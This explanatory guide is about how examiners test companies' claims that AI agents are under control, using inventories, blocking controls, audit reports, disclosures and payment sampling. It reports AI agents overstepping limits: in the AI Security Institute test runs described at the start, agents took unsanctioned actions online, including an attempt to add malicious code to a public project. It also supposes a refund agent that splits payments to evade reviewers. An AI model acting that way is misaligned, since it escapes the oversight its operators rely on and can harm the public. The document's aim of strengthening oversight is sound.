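Agents can often do more than their owners meant them to do. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to contribute malicious code to a public open-source project. They didn't have to break out of the test environment because it allowed more than the testers had intended, a gap that a policy document would not have shown.

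### Why the inventory comes first

The refund claim covers "any of the company's AI agents", so testing it requires a list of those agents. If the list is incomplete, the claim may be false even if every refund in an examiner's sample was properly approved. The missing agents are also probably the least controlled, since somebody usually has to know about an agent to connect it to a control.

IMDA calls the uncontrolled spread of agents inside an organization "agent sprawl." To prevent it, IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity, tying that identity to a person, department or supervising agent, and issuing and tracking all identities and permissions from one central system. For an examiner, each agent's entry should also list the systems the agent can change, the accounts it uses and the controls on it.

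But an inventory is the company's own account of what it runs, so the examiner should compare it with records kept for other purposes.

- **Credentials.** The system that issues access keys can list every account that doesn't belong to a person. Suppose the inventory has four agents that can pay refunds, but nine such accounts can do so. Three of the other five may turn out to be ordinary scheduled programs, one the forgotten pilot account and one the marketing department's agent.
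- **Payment records.** The payment processor records each refund and the account that sent it. If the agents' logs show 181,000 refunds paid in a month and the processor shows 184,500 from non-human accounts, something outside the logs paid the other 3,500.
- **Cloud bills.** AI providers often charge by use, so a charge to a department with no listed agent is a good lead. Employees' expense claims for AI subscriptions can reveal smaller ones.

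None of these records identifies every agent. Two agents that share an access key look like one, and an agent built into software rented for a flat fee may never appear on a cloud bill. An agent that works through an employee's login looks like the employee. IMDA recommends recording whether an agent acts independently or for a specified user, but if a company hasn't done this, the examiner may have to look for unusual activity, such as 900 refunds issued overnight under one clerk's login. Using several records helps because each can reveal agents that another misses.

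Who extracts the records also matters. Payment data is independent of the team that runs the agent when it comes straight from the processor, but not when that team has first put it into a spreadsheet.

### Controls that block, and controls that don't

Companies use the word "control" for measures that would do quite different things to an unapproved $240 refund:

- A blocking control stops it. The payment service rejects any refund above $200 that has no approval attached.
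- An advisory control tells the agent or a person what to do. The agent's instructions might say never to pay more than $200 without asking.
- A recording control leaves an entry in a log.
- A detective control finds it afterward, perhaps in a report that the finance department reads each morning.

Only the blocking control would by itself make the refund claim true. An instruction to the agent may work nearly all the time, but if the agent followed it for 99.5 percent of the 10,000 large refunds, it would still pay 50 a month without approval. IMDA warns that such instructions "may be bypassed or 'forgotten'" and prefers fixed rules in the surrounding system, especially for riskier actions. It makes an exception for risks that are hard to define by rule, such as harmful content, where another AI model may be the most effective safeguard. Suspicious claims are also hard to define by rule,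 unlike a $200 limit.

Blocking controls can be specific. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company whose case appears in IMDA's framework, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent can access and the maximum bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, blocks anything outside it and logs the attempt. This is the company's own description, not a test result, but it would be easy to test.

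Blocking everything would be a mistake, though. Dayos, an automation company that also appears in the framework, lets an agent handle 60 percent of its internal IT requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. Dayos accepts this because the actions are all reversible, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of them every two weeks. The company keeps the agent away from the riskiest 10 percent of requests.

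By that reasoning, a morning report is a poor control on large card refunds, because the customer may have spent the money by then. The report is more useful if the retailer holds each payment for a day, so that someone can still cancel it. A claim about a detective control should therefore state a deadline and a consequence, as in "finance staff review every flagged refund within one working day and can suspend the account that sent it".

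A control's name does not show its type. An "approval" step is advisory if it only notifies a manager. To check this, the examiner should ask what happens to the money if the manager does nothing.

### Three questions from the Justice Department

A claim about one control doesn't cover whether the company has given anyone the time and authority to run it. The best available template for claims about this is probably the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), a guide for prosecutors deciding whether to charge a company and what penalty to seek, since a good program can earn leniency. The guide was first published in 2017, and the September 2024 version includes several passages on AI. In *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, Good, Dunn and colleagues (2024) also recommend it to companies that want to know how prosecutors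 might judge their programs.

Its three main questions are whether the program is well designed, whether it has enough resources and authority to function, and whether it works in practice. The department stresses that the topics under each question are neither a checklist nor a formula, so there is no pass mark.

On design, prosecutors first ask whether the company has understood its own risks. For AI, they ask whether controls ensure that the technology serves only its intended purposes, and what baseline of human decision-making the company uses to assess it. The retailer should therefore be able to explain why the limit is $200. If most of its fraud losses come from refunds between $150 and $200, the reviewers are checking the wrong refunds. It should also know how often human staff paid bad claims before the agent arrived, since a 2 percent error rate could be better or worse than theirs.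 Prosecutors also ask whether people with approval authority know what misconduct to look for and when to report it upward. The split refund, the old account and the unlisted agent are all design failures.

The question about resources is meant to detect what the guide calls a "paper program". If a careful review takes six minutes, reviewing 10,000 refunds a month takes 1,000 hours, or about seven full-time reviewers at 140 hours each. If the retailer employs two, they have around 100 seconds per refund, and the examiner has good reason to doubt the control before looking at any approvals.

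Prosecutors also ask whether compliance staff can access the data they need, and whether the company spends far more on technology to find business than to detect risk. At the retailer, the first question becomes whether the compliance team can look at the payment records itself or must ask the team that runs the agent. Prosecutors also ask whether compliance concerns have ever stopped or changed a deal. For an agent, the equivalent is whether anyone has ever delayed its launch or lowered its limit because reviewers objected. If a company can't name one instance in two years, its reviewers may have had no reason to object, but the company should be able to say what objections they raised, if any.

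The guide's questions about whether the program works cover testing controls, investigating failures and correcting their causes. One is how quickly the company can detect and correct AI decisions that are inconsistent with its values. This may be the most useful question in the guide for an examiner of agents, because the answer is a number. If an agent makes 200,000 decisions a month, an error in its reasoning that takes three days to find could affect about 20,000 of them.

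The department also says that misconduct doesn't by itself show that a program failed. A single unapproved $240 refund would disprove the claim that the control covers every case, but it wouldn't show that the program is a bad one. That depends on how many other unapproved refunds there were, who noticed, and what the company did next.

The guide has weaknesses as a template for agents. Prosecutors apply it to companies already under investigation, and a company could answer many of its questions with a document. For example, it could answer "How is accountability over use of AI monitored and enforced?" with an organization chart. The guide's definition of AI also leaves out robotic process automation and other systems that only follow rules people wrote. That may suit prosecutors, but an examiner shouldn't let a company remove a refund program from the inventory for that reason, because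 a program that can pay refunds can get around the approval step.

### What Singapore and NIST ask of agents

Singapore's framework is more specific about agents. IMDA revised it in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

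Much of the framework consists of measures that organizations "should consider". Under a literal reading, a company that considered a measure and rejected it has done what IMDA asked. The recommendations become testable only once a company adopts them as its own policy, and even then some are much easier to test than others.

| IMDA's recommendation | Testable as written? | How to test it, or what is missing |
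|---|---|---|
| Each agent has a unique identity, tied to someone accountable | Yes | Look for accounts that agents share or that nobody owns |
| A central system issues and tracks all agent identities and permissions | Yes | Compare it with credentials, payment records and cloud bills |
| Users can't give an agent more authority than they have | Yes | Have a clerk with a $100 limit try to authorize a $150 refund |
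| The system refuses actions when the approval process fails | Yes | Disconnect approvals in a test copy and request a $240 refund |
| Nobody can delete the records of an agent's failures | Yes | Have an administrator try it on a test record |
| Agents get only the tools and data their task requires | Partly | The company must first define the task and what it requires |
| Changes such as a new model trigger a review | Partly | The company must list its triggers; the examiner can then compare dates |
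| A person approves actions at "significant checkpoints" | No | IMDA gives examples, but the company decides what is significant |
| Responses to alerts include "some degree of human review" | No | Almost any amount would satisfy it |

In one of the framework's case studies, City Developments, a Singapore property company, wanted to test the claim that people using its internal agent could obtain only the information they had a right to see. A single leaked figure would disprove this claim. The consultancy Knovel Engineering set up a grid of seven user accounts and four areas of data. Its testers logged in with restricted accounts and asked increasingly indirect questions about areas those accounts couldn't access. For example, a property user asked about a hotel's revenue. The testers then compared the answers with those that authorized users received.

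In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards and guidance, has mostly published plans and questions about agents so far. In February 2026, NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* outlined work on industry standards, open-source protocols, and research into agent security and identity, with guidelines to come later. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a draft concept paper from the same month, contains questions for public comment, including how an organization might identify its agents, but no requirements for companies to comply with. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports over 600 formal responses. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*,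 the project doesn't aim to cover outside agents from untrusted sources. That would presumably exclude a customer's own shopping agent that writes to the retailer demanding a refund.

NIST is also adapting its general catalog of security controls to AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists single agents and groups of agents among the proposed uses, but in October 2026 the only outline posted there was for predictive AI. (The title refers to "super intelligence" because an executive order in September 2026 told federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence".)

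The most concrete American document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy them. Some would be easy to turn into testable claims. For example, one practice is to verify and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume work after an incident, and an examiner could check whether the verification was recorded before the restart.

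The document also defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that compromise the operator's policies or controls, without being told to by the operator or an attacker. If the refund agent began splitting large refunds on its own to avoid the reviewers, that would probably qualify. It would not qualify if a fraudster tricked the agent into splitting them or an engineer had programmed it to pay by item, because the instruction would have come from an attacker or the operator. All three cases would produce the same pair of $190 payments without a reviewer, so a retailer that counted only control incidents could report none even if the approval step failed every day.

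## What policies, certificates and public disclosures can show

Once an examiner has a claim that can be tested, the company will usually offer documents to support it. The hypothetical retailer might provide its agent policy, a security report from an accounting firm and a certificate for its AI management. These all make it somewhat more likely that large refunds wait for a reviewer, but they are weaker evidence if many companies whose controls don't constrain their agents could have produced the same documents.

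### How much a document should change an examiner's mind

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a sign indicates substantive controls. It is the share of companies with substantive controls ("substantive adopters") that show the sign, divided by the share of companies with ceremonial ones ("ceremonial adopters") that show it. After seeing the sign, the examiner multiplies the initial odds that the control is substantive by this ratio to get the new odds.

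Suppose an examiner thinks the retailer's approval step is as likely to be substantive as ceremonial, which gives odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that 90 percent of substantive adopters hold a certificate, but so do 75 percent of ceremonial ones. A certificate then multiplies the odds by 90/75, or 1.2, making them 1.2 to 1. The probability that the step is substantive rises only from 50 percent to about 55 percent (1.2/2.2).

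Suppose the examiner submits a plainly false refund claim to see whether a reviewer refuses it. If 90 percent of substantive adopters would pass this test but only 10 percent of ceremonial ones would, the likelihood ratio is 9, and a pass raises the probability that the adopter is substantive from 50 to 90 percent. These percentages are invented, and an examiner of real agent controls would have to estimate them.

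| What the examiner learns | Substantive adopters | Ceremonial adopters | Likelihood ratio | Probability of substance, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company has the certificate | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 55% |
| The company lacks the certificate | 10% | 25% | 0.4 | 29% |
| The control passes the test | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| The control fails the test | 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 10% |

With these numbers, lacking the certificate matters more than having it, because almost everybody has it. (This assumes that somebody has asked the company for one. A small firm whose customers never raised the subject may not have bothered.)

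The result also depends on the examiner's initial estimate. If the retailer has a poor compliance record and the examiner starts at 20 percent, the certificate raises the probability to 23 percent and the passed test raises it to 69 percent.

A sign that a control works is informative if it is much harder to produce when the control doesn't work. Signs that are easy to fake carry little information, because companies that adopt controls only for show will have them too. If a certificate costs $50,000 whether or not the controls work, both kinds of company will buy it when a big enough contract depends on it. Asking for the refunds that reviewers refused last Tuesday is a better test and takes little effort. A company with working reviewers can answer in minutes, while one without them has to admit it or invent records.

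It's also easy to count the same evidence several times. Three independent signs, each with a ratio of 1.2, have a combined ratio of about 1.7, which would move the probability from 50 to 63 percent. But if one consultant wrote the retailer's policy, its risk assessment and the security page on its website in the same week, those documents are closer to one sign than three.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 42001 cover

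Business customers often ask a software company for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, which an independent accounting firm issues under the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The software company describes its system, lists its controls and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The accounting firm examines the controls and gives an opinion.

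A type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on one date, so it can be accurate even if someone switched a control off the next day. A type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, often three months to a year.

SOC 2 is an auditor's report, not a certificate. A company can truthfully tell customers that it has a SOC 2 report even if the auditor gave a qualified opinion, which means that something important fell short. The examiner therefore needs to read the report, because a SOC 2 badge on the company's website doesn't show the auditor's opinion.

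ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI. It sets requirements for what it calls an AI management system: the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews through which an organization runs its AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) helped write the standard but doesn't certify anyone. Separate certification bodies audit the company and issue the certificate, usually for three years with shorter checks in between. (With both ISO 42001 and SOC 2, the company being examined normally pays the examiner.)

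Neither a SOC 2 report nor an ISO 42001 certificate shows whether a reviewer sees every refund above $200. SOC 2's criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and the company lists the controls it uses to meet them. If the retailer's list includes controls for staff laptops and the customer database but not for refund approvals, a clean report provides no evidence about those approvals. ISO 42001 is about AI, but a certificate certifies that the company has a process for managing AI risks, not that the payment service enforces a particular limit.

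Jeff Brown, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), similarly argues that type 2 reports were never meant to guarantee security, since they cover only specific controls during a limited period. The limited period is a particular problem with agents, which change quickly. A report on January to June can't cover an agent that went live in August, and it may be a poor guide to one that switched to a new AI model in July.

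Another gap appears when the retailer builds its agent on a software vendor's platform, because the vendor's SOC 2 report covers the vendor's controls, but the retailer sets the $200 limit. HubSpot's agent builder, Breeze, divides responsibility this way. Staufer and colleagues found that HubSpot lists compliance credentials such as SOC 2 for Breeze, while the customer is responsible for guardrails specific to an agent. A customer therefore can't rely on HubSpot's report as evidence that its own agent's guardrails work.

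An examiner reading a SOC 2 report should start with its scope, dates and list of controls before turning to the auditor's opinion. For ISO 42001, the useful information is in the certificate's scope and the "statement of applicability", where the company records which of the standard's listed controls it uses and why it leaves out the rest.

### The Delve case

All of this assumes that the auditor did the work. A dispute in March 2026 over Delve, an American start-up that sells software for getting through SOC 2 and similar audits, cast doubt on that. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* (2026), Delve told the magazine in January that it had more than 1,000 customers.

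DeepDelver, an anonymous customer who compared notes with people at other client companies, alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the start-up fabricated evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for them, and sent clients to audit firms that signed without checking. DeepDelver's main evidence was a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of clients' draft reports.

DeepDelver searched 494 SOC 2 reports for one sentence, about software that scans employees' devices, and found it in 493 of them. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a post by a company that sells whistleblowing software, repeats the best-known version of this figure, that 493 of the 494 reports were nearly identical. One shared sentence doesn't establish that, since the reports could differ everywhere else. But other sentences also recurred, including an ungrammatical one that appeared in 492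 reports, and DeepDelver claims that clients supplied only a signature, a short company description, a network diagram and an organization chart.

DeepDelver also makes a more serious allegation, that some drafts contained the auditor's tests, results and final opinion before the client had filled in the description of its own company. If that is right, somebody wrote the opinion before the auditor could have known what the system was.

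Delve denied the accusations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says it doesn't issue audit reports. According to Delve, it collects evidence, gives auditors access to it and provides a draft for customers to edit, and licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. Delve also says that reports overlap because clients adopt standard sets of controls, and that its ready-made policies and board minutes are only templates.

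The point about standard controls is fair, but Delve's own sequence puts the draft before the testing. This is harmless if the draft leaves the results blank, and the two sides disagree about whether it did. The leaked files were drafts, so the best evidence would come from comparing them with the signed versions to see whether the auditors changed anything.

Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later took a softer line in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, apologizing to customers for the inconvenience and conceding that the company had fallen short of its own standards as it grew. He announced free repeat audits, the removal of some audit firms from Delve's network, and a halt to any automation involved in audit work. He also called the posts a smear campaign based on fabricated claims and on data that an attacker had stolen after buying Delve's product under false pretenses.

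Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator* reports that Delve then lost the backing of Y Combinator, a start-up program. According to WeMoral, a class action naming Delve was filed in a federal court in California on April 21. Neither event proves the accusations, since an investor may leave to protect its reputation and a complaint contains only one side's claims. Both sides agree that an internal spreadsheet tracking clients' audits got out, but they dispute whether the evidence was fake and whether the auditors did any testing of their own.

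Part of DeepDelver's story is useful however that dispute ends, because it is an admission against DeepDelver's own interest. DeepDelver's company adopted policies that it knew were inaccurate because nobody had time to rewrite them. Some corporate customers accepted its SOC 2 report without reading it. Others asked for the latest risk assessment or a penetration test report (in a penetration test, hired experts try to break into a system). They learned a lot from that one request, after learning almost nothing from the SOC 2 report. The company had only a ready-made risk assessment and no penetration test, and it lost several deals.

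### Checks on the documents themselves

Examiners can borrow instructions that the accounting profession has since given its own reviewers. American firms that do SOC 2 work must periodically have other accountants review its quality. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes an alert issued to these reviewers in May. According to the alert, a firm's engagements don't meet professional standards if their reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures are identical. Concern about audit software predates the Delve affair. Maner CPA's *Completing Peer Review Engagement Profiles* cites a December 2022 alert that auditors might rely too heavily on information from SOC 2 tools.

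Duplicated text is the easiest thing to look for. According to Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Audit Quality Faces New Pressure As Vendor Risk Grows*, the guidance has reviewers compare several of a firm's SOC 2 engagements, often about five, with one another and with the previous year's reports. Shared wording in the list of controls means little, for the reason Delve gives, but shared wording in the system description, sample selection or results is much harder to explain. An examiner who has only one company's report can still compare it with last year's and look for sentences that don't fit the company. If the retailer has never trained a model but its agent policy has a page on protecting model-training data, nobody adapted the policy to the business.

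Dates are the next thing to check. A conclusion shouldn't be older than the evidence for it, and a policy that took effect in May can't have governed the agent in March. DeepDelver alleges that Delve's software let a new client publish a full page of security measures before doing any of the work. An examiner can test for this at any company by asking when the page was published and when each measure on it began. Some odd dates have innocent explanations. A file may carry its template's creation date, and auditors prepare report shells early, so it's worth asking for the version history before drawing a conclusion.

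A report with no exceptions anywhere also deserves a second look, though some controls do run without a fault for months. In all 259 type 2 reports in the leak, DeepDelver found the same four controls marked as impossible to test because the event that would trigger them hadn't happened. One of these controls was deleting a customer's data when the customer leaves. If each of the 259 companies independently had a 1 percent chance of losing a customer during the audit period, the chance that none of them did would be about 7 percent. At a more realistic 10 percent, it would be less than one in a hundred billion.

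An examiner reporting on a retailer might accurately write "no exceptions noted" beside an AI agent's shutdown procedure because nobody used the procedure that year. That entry shouldn't count as a pass, since the examiner has learned nothing about whether the procedure works.

Another of the four entries had a different fault. The company's cyberattack insurance was listed as untestable because no attack had occurred, but an auditor can check whether a company has insurance by reading the policy. An examiner can compare each control with its stated result in an afternoon, and doing so can reveal a conclusion that nobody thought about.

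Each of these checks can expose a bad document, but a careful forger would pass them too, so passing is weak evidence that the controls work. IANS also recommends picking five to ten controls at random and verifying that the underlying evidence exists and is current, which is harder to fake.

### What agent developers disclose

An examiner without access to a company often has only what the company publishes, which for agents isn't much. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, such as whether the developer had published safety evaluations or let outsiders test the product. Of the 240 safety entries, 135 were blank because the researchers found no public information.

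The blanks were most common for the agents that businesses use to automate their work, which are the ones an auditor is most likely to meet. The rate was 66 percent for these agents and 44 percent for chat products. Developers of the business agents treated safety mainly as compliance and data security. Across all 30 products, 25 had a documented compliance standard, but only 5 had published results from the developer's own safety tests, and the researchers found evidence of outside testing for just 3. Four had a safety report that covered the agent itself and not only the AI model inside it.

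One would expect this pattern if developers publish what customers ask for. A credential that most of the market holds does little to distinguish good controls from bad ones, but published test results might help if they include failures.

Seven of the researchers filled in the entries, a second person checked each one, and the developers had four weeks to send corrections. Only 4 of the 30 cases drew substantive comments, so some blanks may be mistakes that nobody corrected. Complete disclosure is also no guarantee against trouble. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, and it was also among the eight with known security incidents or reported concerns. (People may look harder at products that are better documented.)

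### Scoring companies on their promises

A second project tried to measure whether companies had kept specific promises. In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on documents they had released by the end of 2024.

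The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI had the highest score at 83 percent and Apple the lowest at 13. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 entries, about three quarters, before the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments themselves, since it's hard to say what would count as keeping a promise to "advance privacy".

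Some of the high scores mean very little. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum for sharing information, because all had joined a consortium run by the government's AI Safety Institute. Since every company got this point, it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't help distinguish one company from another. By contrast, only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government. The companies also averaged 92 percent on labeling AI-made images and audio, but half of them received the points automatically because they had no product that made any.

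Model-weight security had the lowest scores, and 11 companies got zero. The abstract gives the average as 17 percent, but the results section gives it as 22.9 percent. The second figure can't be right, because only five companies scored above zero and none scored above 66.7 percent, so the average could be at most about 21 percent.

Large, established AI developers scored highest overall. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. The members may well have kept more of their promises, but they probably also have more people writing about what they do, and a score based on published documents can't distinguish between these explanations.

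### What silence means

A zero in the study by Wang and colleagues means that they found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report to the public, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about how it protects its model weights. Staufer and colleagues make the same distinction in their records. They write "None found" when they saw no information and "None" only when they could confirm that the feature was absent. An examiner's notes should do likewise. (The same ambiguity arises under New York City's law on hiring algorithms, where an employer that posts no audit may have decided that the law doesn't apply to it.)

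When most companies publish nothing about their agent controls, a company's silence is almost worthless as evidence. Suppose 30 percent of companies with substantive controls publish details about them, and 20 percent of companies with ceremonial ones do. The likelihood ratio for silence is then 70/80, so if a company publishes nothing, the probability that its controls are substantive falls from 50 percent to about 47.

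Refusing to give an examiner evidence is a stronger sign of ceremonial controls than not publishing it. If a regulator with a legal right to the refund records asks for them in confidence, most of the usual excuses for withholding them no longer apply. If, for example, 5 percent of companies with substantive controls and 50 percent of those with ceremonial controls would fail to produce the records, then a failure to produce them lowers the probability that a company's controls are substantive from 50 percent to about 9 percent. An examiner who finds no public evidence should therefore ask the company for it directly before recording a gap, and should write down the company's answer.

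### What documents are good for

Documents are useful even to a reader who doesn't believe them, because they record what the company claimed, when it claimed it and who signed. If the retailer's SOC 2 report describes human approval of every refund above $200, the company can't easily claim later that it meant only refunds requested by chat. The statement that managers sign for the report is especially valuable because it ties named people to a description that an examiner can test.

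Vague documents are less useful for judging whether controls constrain behavior. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also suggest that companies could report after six months on what they have done.

Documents can also contradict one another, which is hard for companies to prevent because different departments write them for different readers. A sales team may promise customers constant human oversight while the finance team's budget pays for two reviewers. In the Delve dispute, Kaushik blamed human error for the spreadsheet's exposure in an email to customers, which DeepDelver reproduces, but his later statement described a targeted cyberattack. Both could be true if somebody downloaded a file that staff had left open, but a customer would be right to ask about the difference.

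To look for contradictions at the retailer, the examiner might collect every document that mentions refund approvals, including contracts, job advertisements, insurance forms and staff schedules. Suppose the retailer has promised a large client in a contract that a person approves each refund above $200 "at all hours", but the schedule lists no reviewers between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Either large refunds wait until morning, or something other than a person is approving them. The examiner can ask the manager which it is and check the answer against the payment service's log for any one night.

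## Testing technical controls with logs, samples and planted violations

Suppose the manager replies that large refunds wait until morning. The examiner now has one person's word for it. Financial auditors have long had to decide how far to trust such answers, and most of their rules carry over to technical controls on agents, meaning controls that software enforces, such as a spending limit or the hold on a refund that still needs approval. (Whether the reviewer who then gets the refund judges it well is harder to test.)

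### From asking to repeating the control

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing companies listed in the United States. Its *AS 2201*, a standard for auditing financial controls, ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From weakest to strongest, they are asking people, observing the work, inspecting documents and re-performing the control.

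Asking people about a control is quick and can reveal things that nobody wrote down, but the standard doesn't accept their answers as sufficient evidence that the control works. An engineer who says that every large refund waits for approval may be describing the system as he built it, without knowing that a colleague later changed it.

Observing the control is a little better, but an examiner who watches the payment service hold a $240 refund learns only that it held that one refund while she was watching.

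Documents cover more time. If they are complete, the approval log, the payment service's settings and the history of changes to those settings can show what happened over several months.

An examiner re-performs a control by independently repeating its work. She might take the raw list of March refunds, use her own script to work out which ones should have waited, and compare her results with what the payment service did. If the two disagree, either the control is faulty or somebody has misunderstood the rule.

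All of these methods have trouble with situations that never came up. If nobody requested a $2,000 refund in March, repeating March's checks reveals little about how the system would treat one. An examiner can fill this gap with a planted violation, a harmless test case that breaks a rule, to see whether the control catches it. Planted violations aren't on the PCAOB's list, but they can provide stronger evidence than re-performance because the examiner chooses the situation and already knows the right answer.

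The standard also warns against inferring that a control works from the absence of errors in the accounts. Low fraud losses last quarter may mean only that few people attempted fraud. It generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it is working, so it makes sense to begin with the easiest tests. If an engineer mentions that someone switched off the approval step in May, and the settings confirm it, the examiner can skip testing a sample.

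Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor who has tested an automated control can rely on it in later years without repeating the test, if the company's controls over software changes are sound and the auditor verifies that the automated control hasn't changed. That is reasonable for a fixed rule like the $200 limit, but an unchanged rule can stop working when the data it checks changes. The standard's example is a control designed for positive amounts, which fails once the company starts recording negative ones. Similarly, a limit that checks only the number and not the currency would let a £190 refund through after the retailer opened in Britain, although £190 is worth more than $200.

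This shortcut is poorly suited to a control that relies on an AI model, for instance to flag suspicious claims. If the supplier updates the model or an engineer rewords its instructions, last year's result is weak evidence about this year's control.

### Starting from the payments

A sample can contain only what is in the list it comes from. *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, gives the example of a company that may have left some sales out of its books. Sampling the recorded sales can't reveal the missing ones. The auditor has to sample from a source that includes them, such as shipping documents, and check whether each shipment has a matching recorded sale.

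The retailer's approval log has the same weakness. The approval step writes an entry only when a refund passes through it, so a bypass leaves no entry. An examiner could find a proper approval on every line of the log and still not know how many refunds had bypassed the step. The AUASB, which sets auditing standards in Australia, requires that every item in the population have a chance of selection, but a refund that bypassed the step can't be selected from the approval log.

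So the examiner should start from a record of outcomes, in this case the payment processor's list of money paid, and look for the approval behind each payment. Suppose the processor lists 9,640 refunds above $200 from non-human accounts in March. The approval log has 10,000 requests, of which reviewers approved 9,410 and refused 590. (These numbers are invented, like the rest of the retailer's.)

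The totals differ by 230, but matching each payment to an earlier approval, by refund number and amount, leaves 260 payments unmatched. The difference in totals is smaller because 15 approved refunds were never paid, perhaps because the customer withdrew the claim, and 15 others were paid before anyone approved them. The examiner then investigates the 260 unmatched payments.

| What the examiner finds | Refunds | Bypass? |
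|---|---|---|
| The agent refunded a lost parcel without a request from the customer | 140 | Yes |
| The payment came from the old pilot account | 40 | Yes |
| The marketing department's agent made a goodwill payment | 30 | Yes |
| A reviewer approved the refund after the money had left | 15 | Yes |
| A product recall with a valid written waiver | 35 | No, the policy permits it |

That makes 225 bypasses, or 2.3 percent of the large refunds. A reviewer using the approval log could have found at most the 15 late approvals, and only by comparing its times with the processor's.

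Split refunds need a separate search, because each payment is below the limit. The examiner can add up the refunds on each order over 30 days and pick out the totals above $200. Gift cards and store credit may never go through the payment processor, so the examiner also needs whatever ledger the retailer keeps of issued credit.

It's also worth looking up the 590 refusals in the processor's list. If some of those customers got their money a few days later, in smaller amounts or from another account, the reviewer's refusals didn't stop those refunds.

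Some payments will be impossible to match because a refund number or a record is missing. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should consider why they couldn't test an item and should ordinarily count it as a failure. This seems right for agents too, since a company could improve its results by losing records if untestable payments were left out of the count.

### How much a clean sample shows

A computer can match all 9,640 payments to approvals, so an examiner with complete records doesn't need to sample them to find missing approvals. Sampling is useful when a person has to review each case. Suppose the agent's software has a rule that rejects refunds on items outside the return policy. To know whether the rule worked, somebody has to read the customer's messages and look at the photographs, and nobody can do that for 200,000 decisions a month.

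Say the examiner reads *n* randomly chosen cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, each case has a probability of 1 − *p* of being clean, and the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true rate were above this bound, a sample of size *n* would contain no violations less than one time in 20. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/*n* for reasonably large samples.

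| Random cases, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a month at that rate, in 200,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | about 22,600 |
| 59 | 4.95% | about 9,900 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 200 |

The rule's true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but an examiner who has read 25 clean cases can't exclude a rate of one in nine.

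To show that the rate is below 5 percent, the examiner needs 59 clean cases. In a similar example in the PCAOB standard, if an auditor finds no failures in 60 items, the risk that the true rate exceeds 5 percent may be acceptably low, but two or more failures may make it unacceptably high. The example doesn't cover exactly one failure. By the arithmetic that gives 59, one failure in 60 gives an upper bound of 7.7 percent, and the examiner would need a sample of 93 with one failure to get below 5 percent. She should choose the sample size beforehand, because someone who keeps adding cases until the result looks good has more than a 5 percent chance of passing a bad control.

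The number of cases needed doesn't depend on the size of the company. A retailer that makes 5,000 decisions a month needs the same 59 cases as one that makes 200,000, but a 5 percent failure rate means 250 bad decisions a month at the first company and 10,000 at the second.

In the PCAOB's standard, 5 percent is an example of a tolerable failure rate for an auditor who wants to rely mainly on the sample, and 10 percent or more may be reasonable with support from other tests. Accountants can accept these rates partly because a missed approval often does no harm to the accounts, since the payment may have been proper anyway. The same is true of most refunds. But these rates would be a strange standard for an agent that can delete customer records, where even one failure in 1,000 might be too many.

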